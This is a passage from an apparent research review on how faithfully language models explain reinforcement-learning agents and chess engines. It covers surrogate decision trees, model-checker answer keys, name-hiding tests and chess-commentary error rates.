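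Researchers still judge surrogates mainly by how often their actions match the agent's. *ReShap* (2026) reports this score for decision trees and two kinds of regression across several games. In two of the games, one result is missing because an agent's recorded runs contained fewer than two different actions. A tree with no tests would match such an agent every time without explaining anything. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a tree that played Ms. Pac-Man better than the network it was imitating, so the two must have played differently. Thirty people trained in reinforcement learning then predicted what the tree would do in four situations. Their answers could show that the tree was readable, but not that they understood the network.

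Another option is to check the finished explanation. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* describes software that converts an explanation back into rules and runs them on recorded states. It counts how often the rules give the agent's action and how many states no rule covers. Suppose an overseer writes that the engineer goes to rubble as soon as it finds some. Over many states, a Search engineer would repeatedly break that rule, so the check could expose GPT-4's usual mistake even though a single ambiguous move can't. The same researchers tried using three language models to put their summaries into words, but the models left information out, so the researchers used a template.

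An overseer can also do without a surrogate. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave language models scores, computed from the network itself, for how much each input had influenced its action. In two physics tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, ordinary step-by-step prompting often produced reasoning errors. Having larger models critique and revise their explanations raised agreement with the scores by 17% on average, and further training helped smaller ones more. These explanations depend on the network's own inputs and weights, but any flaw in the scores carries over to them. A high score for "distance to the ground" doesn't show what the network is using that information to achieve.

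### What readers noticed

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations on 29 people, mainly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent, guessed its next move, read an explanation and guessed again. They predicted significantly better with GPT-4's tree-based explanations than with its record-based ones, with the path alone, written in template English, or with no explanation. The odds of a correct guess were between 4 and 18 times as high, though the paper's main text and appendix assign these ratios to different comparisons. Tree-based explanations did about as well as those of a human expert. But that comparison depended on only 16 cases in which one kind led to a correct guess and the other didn't, so it could have missed a real difference.

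When participants compared explanations directly, they clearly preferred GPT-4's tree-based explanations to the bare path, and they preferred the human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. They had no significant preference between tree-based and record-based explanations, even though the record-based ones had helped their predictions much less. In interviews, some said they could see that a record-based explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it made sense in the task and could have been true of an agent with a different policy.

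Participants also had to mark anything false or illogical. In the comparison questions they could see the agent's later moves, and the tutorial had shown them how to use these, with an example in which the medic is described as going to rescue a victim but then walks straight past. But what participants marked as false had no significant relation to what was false. The odds that they marked an error were an estimated 1.6 times as high when there was one. The 95% interval implied by the published figures runs from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have had some ability to detect errors, but the study offers no evidence of it. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody should rely on readers to catch false statements. False statements also had no significant effect on how well people predicted the agent, so better predictions don't show that the individual sentences in an explanation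 are true.

### Faithful enough to be useful?

Zhang and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee an account of how the agent really decides. They think an explanation only needs to be "faithful enough to be *useful*", and that how faithful it must be depends on the purpose and the audience. People already get by with rough ideas of why other people, pets and robots do things.

The argument is sound for predicting the next move in a building like the ones the tree was fitted on, and the participants' guesses support it. Predicting whether the engineer will stop for a newly discovered victim's rubble requires knowing its strategy, which the tree path usually supplies too. The argument is less convincing for a developer who wants to repair a network, because changing the feature that the tree tests may have no effect if the network relies on another.

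Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who judges it and how. Judged by readers' preferences, the record-based explanations are useful, although they misnamed the strategy of every Search agent in the ambiguous states. Judged by predictions, GPT-4 did better with records than with the tree path for Fixed agents. A person with a rough idea of a dog's motives soon finds out when the dog does something else, but someone who reads one explanation of one move may get no such correction. The explanation would at least make clear what kind of claim it was if it read, "A tree that matches this engineer 83% of the time went east because the far room is unexplored."

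### Summaries of a whole policy

A single move can be consistent with many strategies, so an overseer that explains one move has to assume a lot about the agent's strategy. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) instead asked a language model to describe an agent's behaviour across many complete runs. Their software translates each observation and action into English, adds the rewards, and gives GPT-4-turbo 50 runs and a description of the task. If the text is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries. The model writes several versions of its description, and the software keeps one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

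Three of the nine agents were given the same task of finding a key and unlocking a door. One saw a 7×7 area, another saw only 3×3, and the third acted at random. The summaries described the first as turning towards the nearest key or door, the second as following the wall on its right and reacting to nearby objects, and the third as unstructured. They therefore passed what amounts to a replacement test, but these agents were easy to tell apart, since the random one never unlocked the door. Both Search and Rescue agents eventually clear the rubble and rescue people, so they would be a harder test.

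Another random agent played Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. GPT-4-turbo's summary correctly reported repeated failed attempts to craft things, but attributed them to "a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". This described the agent as a bad player, when it was picking actions at random and had no strategy to adapt.

Graduate students who had trained such agents watched two minutes of video of each agent, wrote their own summaries, and then judged the points in GPT-4-turbo's summaries. Across eight agents, the model's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 84% of the model's, with half credit for partial matches. The model's points about the random Crafter agent had the highest acceptance score, 93%. Experts who watch a video can confirm that an agent keeps failing to craft a sword, but they can't see whether it has a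 strategy, so their agreement is good evidence about the agent's behaviour but weak evidence about the reasons for it.

Of 192 people in a separate study, 75.5% preferred the text to a video of selected highlights. Readers of the text were no better at picking out the matching agent from three short clips, although they were more confident for the short-sighted agent. Participants' comments in an earlier version of the work, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), suggest why. They felt that the text revealed what was going on "behind the scenes". One wrote, "I identified many strategies and code that the agent is using", giving turning right at a wall as an example. The agents were trained neural networks, and GPT-4-turbo had inferred the rule from their runs without seeing any code. Admoni, the lead researcher, acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making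 Agents* (2026) that as summaries become more abstract and fluent, it gets harder to tell whether they are faithful.

### Whether current models would do the same

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling are all old models by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the ambiguous-state test with current ones. The nearest evidence is mixed and comes from *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on records of agents in seven control tasks. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The models predicted its next action correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But near the end of a run, when the agent kept accelerating to the right, the models tended to predict that it would brake by accelerating left. Longer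 records didn't correct this.

Lu and colleagues suspect that language models assume an agent acts optimally. They compared the models' judgements of 50 actions with what the agent did and with what a human reviewer considered sensible. GPT-4o agreed slightly more with the reviewer (85%) than with the agent (81%), but GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model agreed more with the agent. The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.45), so the idea remains a hypothesis. Removing the task description generally made the models' predictions worse, so background knowledge also helps an overseer when the agent does roughly what the task calls for.

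Newer models reason much better, but the problem may persist, since GPT-5.4 is slow to use an agent's actions when guessing the agent's goal. Some researchers now train the explainer. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) reward explanations that help evaluators predict the agent's decisions.

Repeating Zhang and colleagues' test would take little effort. The new version could put the records in English, use worked examples that favour neither strategy, and give the task a neutral name. The grader should also give credit for "It could be searching or rescuing", which is the best answer when the overseer has seen only one ambiguous move. If the records also show the engineer passing rubble, the answer should change to "searching".

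## Small games with the name hidden or the answers computed exactly

The phrase "search and rescue" may have encouraged GPT-4 to write about rescue regardless of what the agent did. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model isn't told which game it is seeing. The study used two small games well known to researchers. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes, and sometimes slips sideways. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft upright in a marked area.

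The researchers trained agents on both games and collected 47 failed runs from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander. They then asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 why the agent had failed. For Frozen Lake, the prompt showed the map before and after the last move. For Lunar Lander, it listed the last 50 steps, each with the action, the reward and eight numbers for the craft's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contact. A longer version of each prompt added the game's documentation. The models gave 546 explanations in response to these prompts. For another 132, the researchers took the short Lunar Lander prompt, removed every reference to the game's name and reversed the order of the eight numbers.

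GPT-5 scored every explanation for six qualities, including helpfulness and conciseness. It scored correctness by comparing each explanation with one written by a person. Hiding the game's name made the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 less correct and those from DeepSeek-R1 more correct. Most of the other scores held steady or improved, so the less correct explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 still seemed at least as helpful.

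### Memory or missing labels

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drew on what they remembered about Lunar Lander, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the recorded steps. But disguising the game may also have removed information the models needed to interpret the numbers.

In one published run, the craft's final tilt is 2.06 radians, or about 118 degrees, so it had tipped past its side. Tilt is normally the fifth number, but reversing the order puts it fourth, where vertical speed usually goes. If the numbers had no labels, a model that recognised the game and assumed the usual order would be misled by its memory into thinking the craft was flying upwards. A model that didn't recognise the game would also explain the failure wrongly, because it couldn't know that 2.06 was an angle.

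Adding the documentation to the prompt raised Llama 3.2's median correctness, which suggests that the model needed help interpreting the numbers. The documentation made GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 slightly less correct, perhaps because their training had already covered it. GPT-5 may have been able to recall what each number means from the name alone. An overseer has to be able to read a log before using it as evidence, so this use of memory is not projection. It would be projection to infer that the craft came down too fast from the fact that landers usually do. The correctness scores don't separate these two uses of memory.

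Other experiments show that a model can do worse without the usual cues even when it isn't relying on assumptions about the agent. Lu and colleagues found that removing the step numbers from the log generally made predictions worse in the tests that included the car in the valley. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a test in which a language model saw only actions and the observations that followed, with no name, description or reward. The model worked out how the observations were structured, but in an environment called Corners it confused the agent with the goal in most runs. An overseer that confused the two could not explain the agent correctly, however carefully it read the log.

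A better disguise hides the names but keeps all the rules. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) did this with planning problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A planner's file contains every rule, so the problem is still complete when all the names are replaced with random strings. The table shows how many of 360 problems each model solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
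|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |

All three models did better with familiar names, although the versions with random names contained all the information they needed. DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped the most with random names, so its improvement on the disguised lander probably doesn't mean that it depends less on familiar names in general. The comparison is limited, though, because the models were solving problems here and explaining failures in the lander test.

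Even random names may not hide a familiar problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, including Sokoban, from their structure. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped much, since the model solved seven fewer problems overall in those four kinds and seven fewer in the other four. Reversing eight numbers disguises a game far less, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues accept that it may not have stopped the models from using what they remembered. If the log still contained actions such as "fire main engine", the game would have been easy to guess.

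### What the judge could and couldn't check

GPT-5 judged its own explanations as well as those of the other two models, and language models may favour their own writing. This makes it hard to compare GPT-5 with the other two, but is less likely to explain why its own correctness fell. The wording of the explanations might explain the fall. If the human explanation said that the lander tipped over, and a model that didn't know it was a lander wrote that the fourth number had risen above 2, the judge could have marked a correct explanation as wrong.

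One of the researchers read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, though they call this a plausibility check because only one person did it. Belouadah and colleagues found that a language model's ratings of such explanations agreed strongly with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.77), but their model could check the explanations against influence scores from the agent's own network.

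Suntharamoorthy and colleagues' judge had no such information about the agent, and didn't need it to answer the question. In their published Frozen Lake example, the agent stands to the left of a hole, chooses "right" and ends up in the hole. "It moved right into a hole" correctly explains the failure, but it would be just as correct for any other agent that made the same move, and it doesn't explain why this network chose "right". The researchers say the quality of the policies is mostly irrelevant to their study. Their test therefore shows how well language models read a log, and only indirectly whether the models project their own assumptions onto an agent.

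A follow-up could vary the name and the labels separately. If explanations became less correct when the name was removed but every number kept its label, missing information would be a less likely cause. The researchers could also present the lander's log under the name of a different game. An explanation that matched the false name instead of the log would be clear evidence of projection.

### An answer key for a small grid

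No judge is needed if software can compute the right answers. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) used a *model checker*. This is a program that takes an exact description of a game, works through every state the game can reach, and calculates the probability of winning from each. A chess engine can be used in a similar way to check claims about chess positions.

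In an invented example, a robot has to cross a small room with two icy cells. Moves from ordinary cells always succeed. A move from an icy cell succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise, the robot slides south into a hole. The number in each cell is V, which is explained below.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | wall |
| Row 2 | start, 0.8 | ice, 0.64 | ice, 0.8 | goal, 1 |
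| Row 3 | wall | hole, 0 | hole, 0 | wall |

V(s) is the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from state s, assuming that the robot makes the best possible choices. Q(s, a) is the probability if the robot takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices after that. The two are related by

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over every next state s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions

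where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. From the icy cell at (2,3), going east succeeds with probability 0.8, so V is 0.8 there. From the icy cell at (2,2), the robot has to get off one icy cell and then another, so V is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. At the start, going east leads onto the ice at (2,2), so Q(start, east) = 0.64. Going north lets the robot walk along row 1 and cross only the ice at (2,3), so Q(start, north) = 0.8. North is therefore the best action.

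A *dead end* is a state where V is 0, such as a hole. A *bottleneck* is a state that every successful run has to pass through. To test for one, the model checker turns the cell into a trap and recalculates the robot's chance of success from the start. A trap at (2,3) reduces that chance to 0, so (2,3) is a bottleneck. A trap at (2,2) leaves it at 0.8, because the robot can still go round.

Gross and Spieker turned these quantities into questions for language models, asking how likely success was from a given state, which action was best or worst, how all the actions ranked, whether a state was a bottleneck, and which of two states was safer or more promising. The software prioritised questions that were likely to be hard, such as those where few of the available actions were best or two probabilities were nearly equal.

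### How three models scored

The test covered seven environments, which were Frozen Lake, a water-measuring puzzle, the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle, and tasks involving deliveries, share trading, job scheduling and controlling a dam. Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, averaged 0.85. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51 for random answers.

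Gross and Spieker conclude that Gemma 3 1B does worse than guessing on hard questions because it commits to wrong answers. But this result depends on two types of question in four of the environments, those that compare states for safety and promise. Random answers scored exactly 0 or 1 on them, which suggests that there were very few such questions, yet each type counts equally in the average. Without them, Gemma 3 1B averages about 0.50 and random answers about 0.47. The two larger models beat random answers by too much for this problem to affect their lead.

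Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing and 0.98 on the water puzzle, but only 0.74 on the dam and 0.59 on job scheduling. The first two are famous puzzles, so it may have remembered them. They are also the only two environments without chance, so they may be easier to work out. Hiding the names would help show which explanation is right, and the model checker could still grade the answers.

### Knowing the best move without knowing the robot

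None of these questions mentions a particular agent. In Gross and Spieker's example prompt, the language model is told that it is the agent and has to rank its own available moves. The test therefore can't detect projection, since replacing one trained policy with another wouldn't change any question or score.

Gross and Spieker defend the test as a minimum requirement. They argue that any explanation of a policy's decision consists of claims about the environment, such as that one action is worse than another, so a model that gets these claims wrong can't explain any policy faithfully. This is true of explanations that compare the robot's chances, but not of all explanations. An overseer who knows none of the probabilities could still correctly report that a robot goes east whenever it can.

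An overseer can also meet the requirement and still misdescribe the robot. Suppose a trained robot in the icy room goes north from the start and east to (1,2), but then turns south onto the ice at (2,2) and heads east for the goal. When asked why the robot went north at the start, an overseer that knows every V and Q answers, "To stay off the first icy cell, which gives it an 80% chance of reaching the goal." That would be a good reason to go north, and the 80% figure matches the answer key. But this robot steps on the first icy cell in every run, and its chance of reaching the goal is 64%.

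The overseer could make the opposite mistake about a robot that goes east from the start, calling this an error because it is the worse action according to the answer key. V and Q count only whether the robot arrives, not how long it takes, but training often makes later rewards worth less. If each extra step makes the reward worth 15% less, the northern route's two extra steps reduce its value to 0.8 × 0.85², or about 0.58, compared with 0.64 for going east. Going east is then the right choice by the standard the robot was trained on.

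Taking the best action every time doesn't guarantee success either. A robot that steps back and forth between the start and (1,1) never reaches the goal, even though each step is a best action, because Q assumes that the robot will play well from the next step onwards. Gross and Spieker likewise note that a language model may name the best actions correctly and still not reach the goal if it has to play.

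Language models may tend to assume that agents play well. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked several models to predict people's choices between thousands of pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict monkeys' choices, GPT-4o made predictions that were less rational and closer to what people had done. It therefore based its predictions partly on the kind of agent it was told about, and an overseer might similarly base its predictions partly on the name of a game.

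GPT-4o is an old model, but readers may share its assumption that the robot plays well. Liu and colleagues cite psychological research in which people interpret each other's choices as if they were rational, and GPT-4o's inferences about what people wanted closely matched people's own inferences. A reader who makes the same assumption about the robot is likely to find the overseer's answer about the ice convincing.

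### Checking claims about one policy

The same software can check claims about the robot itself. Gross and Spieker write that questions about a fixed policy "fit the same scheme", but they didn't test any.

1. Start in the first state and ask the trained policy which action it takes there.
2. Record every state that the action could lead to, with its probability, and repeat for each new state. The result is a *Markov chain*, a map of everything this policy could do in the game.
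3. Turn the overseer's explanation into claims that the software can check, such as "The robot avoids the first icy cell."
4. Have the model checker calculate whether each claim is true of the chain.
5. Repeat with a different policy, as in the replacement test.

The calculation is simpler than before, because the policy has already made every choice. If π(s) is the action that the policy takes in s, its chance of success is

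V_π(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · V_π(s′)

The table compares the best possible play with the robot that goes north and then turns onto the ice.

| | Best possible play | This robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Chance of stepping on the ice at (2,2) | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage of going north rather than east at the start | 0.16 | 0 |

The last row contradicts the overseer's reason most directly. Going north does not improve this robot's chances, because it later walks onto the same ice anyway. An overseer given only the best possible play would get all three rows wrong.

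This version needs an exact description of the game and a policy that the software can query, so it can be used to test overseers, but most users couldn't run it. It also works only when the number of states is finite and manageable. Frozen Lake meets this condition, but in Lunar Lander position, speed and tilt are continuous numbers, which would first have to be rounded to a limited set of values. The name-hiding experiment could therefore be repeated on Frozen Lake with questions about the trained agent, and the model checker could replace GPT-5 as the judge.

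### An optimal policy with an unexpected basis

A Markov chain describes what a policy does but may not show why. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives an example from a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation is based on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It has 716 patient conditions, each described by 47 measurements, and 25 treatments that combine different doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure.

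Gross trained a neural network to choose the treatments, and the model checker calculated that simulated patients survived with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in the simulation. An overseer might reasonably explain that the network gives fluids because the patient's condition is worsening.

To see what the network relied on, Gross disconnected one input at a time and recalculated the survival rate. The rate fell most when the disconnected input was the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours. A second method, which shuffles the values of one input and checks whether the chosen treatment changes, ranked the same input most important in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to how the patient's organs are functioning. That could fail with real patients if their past doses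 and current condition relate differently than they do in the simulation.

The measurements don't fully support Gross's explanation. They show that the previous dose has a strong influence, but not how the network uses it. Sicker patients may have received more fluid, so the network could be using the previous dose as a sign of how ill the patient is.

Even so, neither answer key would be enough in this example. The overseer's explanation would score better on questions about optimal play, and the Markov chain could be used to confirm that the network gives the right treatments, but neither would test whether the network increased the fluids because blood pressure had fallen. To test that, somebody would have to change the blood pressure reading, leave the other 46 measurements alone, and see whether the network chose a different dose.

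## Chess commentary on moves chosen by an engine

A model checker can work through every state of Frozen Lake, but chess has far too many positions for that. Chess engines still play better than any person, and much better than general language models, so an overseer that explains an engine's move has far less knowledge of the game than the engine does. But the overseer was trained on a great deal of chess writing and can produce a paragraph about weak squares and attacking chances for any move.

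### How an engine chooses a move

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes engines as having two parts. A *search* tries out moves, replies and further moves, and an *evaluator* gives a number to each position the search reaches. The number is usually in *centipawns*, hundredths of the value of a pawn.

In an invented example, White has two possible moves. After move A, Black's two replies lead to positions worth +30 and +100 for White. After move B, they lead to positions worth +250 and −200. The engine scores each move by the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +30 and B is worth −200, and it plays A. A real search goes much deeper, but it also outputs a move, a number, and the sequence of best moves it found for both sides.

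A chess engine's output doesn't include a reason in words. Programmers used to write the evaluator by hand, with separate terms for features such as king safety, so a person could at least see which term had made the difference. In the strongest engines today, including Stockfish, the evaluator is a neural network. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program of the same kind.

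The record of the search doesn't establish the conceptual reason for a choice either. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that, mathematically, AlphaZero chooses a line because each move in it has the highest estimated value for the player making it. Many conceptual explanations may fit the same line. It may increase something useful, such as piece activity, or avoid something harmful, such as losing a piece. AlphaZero may also have picked arbitrarily between lines of nearly equal value. In that case, there is no true conceptual reason for preferring the line, but a language model will usually supply one when asked.

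### Checking commentary claim by claim

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make false statements when they explain chess moves. The test set had 325 pairs of a position and a move: 75 from a classic textbook, 50 from the 2026 Candidates tournaments, and 200 from a set of 100 difficult positions. Each difficult position appeared twice, once with the engine's best move and once with a mistake that a program trained on human games predicted people would make. Six language models explained each move as if to a club player, and four of them did so again with access to chess tools, including Stockfish.

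The grading had three steps.

1. GPT-5.4 splits the commentary into single claims, and splits those into smaller ones that software can check.
2. It calls on chess tools, which can list the squares a piece attacks, test whether a move is legal or run Stockfish, and decides whether each small claim holds. A claim passes only if all its parts do.
3. For the 125 positions with expert notes, it counts how many of the expert's points the commentary covers.

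According to one sentence of commentary, moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file (the fifth column). The first part was true, since the queen had come from b1, on the edge of the board. The second was false. The queen would have attacked the bishop on an empty board, because they stood on the same row, but it did not attack b4 in this position. The third was also false, because a pawn on e5 blocked the file. The claim as a whole failed because two of its three parts were false.

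The table shows what share of the small claims were false and what share of the experts' points the commentary covered.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert points, no tools | Expert points, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
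| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – |

Tools more than halved GPT-5.4's error rate but did not help it cover more of the experts' points. Gemini's coverage fell with tools because it used up its tool calls and wrote nothing about 25 of the 125 positions. The best overall coverage was only about 58%. Choosing the best commentary for each position would have raised coverage to 83%, which shows that the models missed different points.

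Hebbar and colleagues also checked whether the commentary recognised bad moves. They converted the engine's evaluation c, in centipawns, to an estimated chance of winning:

W(c) = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Losing a pawn in a level position lowers this chance from 50% to about 41%, but losing one when ten pawns ahead lowers it only from 97.5% to 96.5%. A move counted as bad if it lowered the chance by more than 20 percentage points. Of the 265 clear-cut moves, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only 5 of them were bad. Picking 39 moves at random would have caught about 6 bad ones. With tools, GPT-5.4 caught all 41. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this mainly shows it could use Stockfish's evaluation.

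Newer models play better, but the evidence on their commentary is less direct. Bhaskar and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol on 1,000 positions from human games. Its recommended move avoided a serious mistake 86.8% of the time, but its supporting sequence of moves was free of mistakes only 61.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on both measures. These figures don't count false statements in the prose, so they aren't comparable with GPT-5.4's 22.0%, but they suggest that longer sequences are still a weak point. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained to write commentary. Training made them misread the board less often, but they still had trouble keeping track of it over several moves.

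### A judge that shares the explainer's ignorance

Having a language model grade each commentary as a whole would take less work. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) built such a judge, GCC-Eval, in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*. It uses an engine's evaluation to help it score commentary from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Hebbar and colleagues found that GCC-Eval had given 4.9 out of 5 to a fluent commentary that had errors in two of its three main claims and mentioned none of the expert's key ideas.

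To see whether this was a fluke, they ran GCC-Eval on 1,948 commentaries, including 451 in which their own method had found at least half of the small claims false. GCC-Eval still gave a third of those 451 a relevance score of 4 or more. Among the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, 96.9% scored that high. The share was the same for the mostly false ones, so a high score did not help a reader judge which of GPT-5.4's commentaries to believe.

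GCC-Eval doesn't score correctness, and Kim and colleagues asked people to rate that separately. The scores it does give agreed moderately with human ratings. But a reader who can't follow the chess is unlikely to realize that commentary scoring 4.9 out of 5 for relevance may still be wrong.

The judge can make the same mistakes as the explainer. If one language model overlooks a piece between the queen and b4 and writes that the queen attacks b4, another may well overlook the same piece. To test how much tools help, Hebbar and colleagues used 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as false. GPT-5.4 missed 14 of these claims without tools and 6 with tools.

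The judge, GPT-5.4, had tools but still had to interpret their output. One claim was that White couldn't prevent a knight from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 found that the knight could still go there after several White replies, and wrongly counted this against the claim. The human players usually agreed when it rejected a claim, but much less often when it accepted one. The error rates in the table are therefore estimates that depend on the judge.

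A judge may also favour its own writing. Hebbar and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Both judges put Gemini's commentary first and GPT-5.4's second, so self-preference can't explain that ranking. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade how well several models used chess concepts, and it gave its own explanations the highest score, 3.61 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for Gemini's. Gemini was the stronger player, so a second judge would be useful there too.

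### True of the position, but not the engine's reason

Suppose a commentary passes every one of these checks. It may still not say why the engine chose the move.

In one of Hebbar and colleagues' examples, Black gives check by moving the queen to h4. The expert noted that the white king has to go to g1 and that Black can then win the white queen by capturing on g2 with the rook. One commentary included both points. According to another, the queen was safe on h4 and targeted a square near the king, and the rook already controlled the g-file. These claims were defensible, and the commentary was right that the move was strong, but it didn't mention the rook capture and received no credit for coverage.

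The first commentary is clearly better for a student, but the expert's notes explain what makes the move good in that position. An engine might have chosen the same move because its evaluator gave a high value to positions with the king on g1, even if its search never reached the rook capture. The board, the move and the expert's notes would be the same, so the first commentary would get the same score.

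Without tools, the language model received only the position and the move. The prompt would have been identical if Leela or a person had chosen the move instead of Stockfish, so the commentary could not depend on who chose it. With tools, the commentary can depend on Stockfish, but that helps to explain the choice only if Stockfish made it. Hebbar and colleagues picked only 100 of the 325 moves for being the engine's first choice. Another 125 came from games between people, though Stockfish might have chosen some of the same moves, and the last 100 were predicted human mistakes.

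The grading couldn't reveal the problem either. GPT-5.4 was instructed to discard claims about what a player intended or feared, and to accept a plan if its moves were possible. If a commentary said, "The engine pushed the pawn to h6 because it wanted to keep the bishop off g5," GPT-5.4 would at most check whether the pawn keeps the bishop off g5. This is reasonable for teaching material, which was Hebbar and colleagues' concern. A club player usually wants to know why a move works, and a true answer is useful regardless of how the engine chose the move.

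Finding the engine's reason requires experimenting on the engine. In the example with the check on h4, someone could rerun the search with the rook capture on g2 excluded. If the engine now chooses another move, its original choice depended on that capture. If it still gives the check, the capture wasn't necessary, and an explanation that rests on it alone is wrong about this engine. Excluding the capture is a cleaner test than moving a piece, because any change to the board could create new reasons for the same move.

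### Concepts taken from a chess network

An overseer could also look inside the engine for human chess concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of these concepts correspond to patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Kim and colleagues used such patterns in Leela's network to guide GPT-4o's commentary.

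1. They took 200,000 positions and had Stockfish 8, an older engine with a hand-written evaluator, score each one on 21 named concepts, such as White's king safety.
2. For each concept, they recorded the activity of Leela's network on the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring positions.
3. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from that activity. It draws a flat boundary between them, and a position's distance from the boundary is its concept score.
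4. To explain a move, the software compares the scores before and after it. If the score for White's king safety drops sharply and the others hardly change, king safety goes to the top of the list.
5. GPT-4o receives the top concepts along with the engine's evaluation and a list of attacks on the board, and writes the commentary.

The classifiers were right 91% of the time on average. Five strong amateur players then rated commentary on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness was 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 when it had the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 when it also had the concepts. Comments by people scored 0.62. The concepts reduced mistakes about pieces and immediate tactics, but mistakes about long-term advantages and the overall strength of a move remained about as common.

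The concepts made the commentary more accurate about the board, but they don't show why Leela would choose a move. The moves in this test came from games between people on an online forum, so Leela hadn't chosen them. Even if Leela had chosen a move, the resulting change in king safety might not have been a reason for the choice. A classifier can also extract information that a network contains but doesn't use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish's own formulas would give more accurate concept scores. If commentary based on those formulas turned out much the same, Leela would have contributed little to it.

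A separate experiment suggests that concepts work partly as hints. In positions with a checkmate in one move, GPT-4o found the checkmate 56% of the time. This rose to 74% when the prompt correctly mentioned that there was one, though GPT-4o still had to work out the move itself.

Human concepts may also be hardest to find in the parts of a network that contribute most to its play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could read these concepts from the early layers of a grandmaster-level network with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers that make it play so well. Kim and colleagues did better in a late layer of Leela, but they used a different network and compared only extreme positions, which are easier to tell apart.

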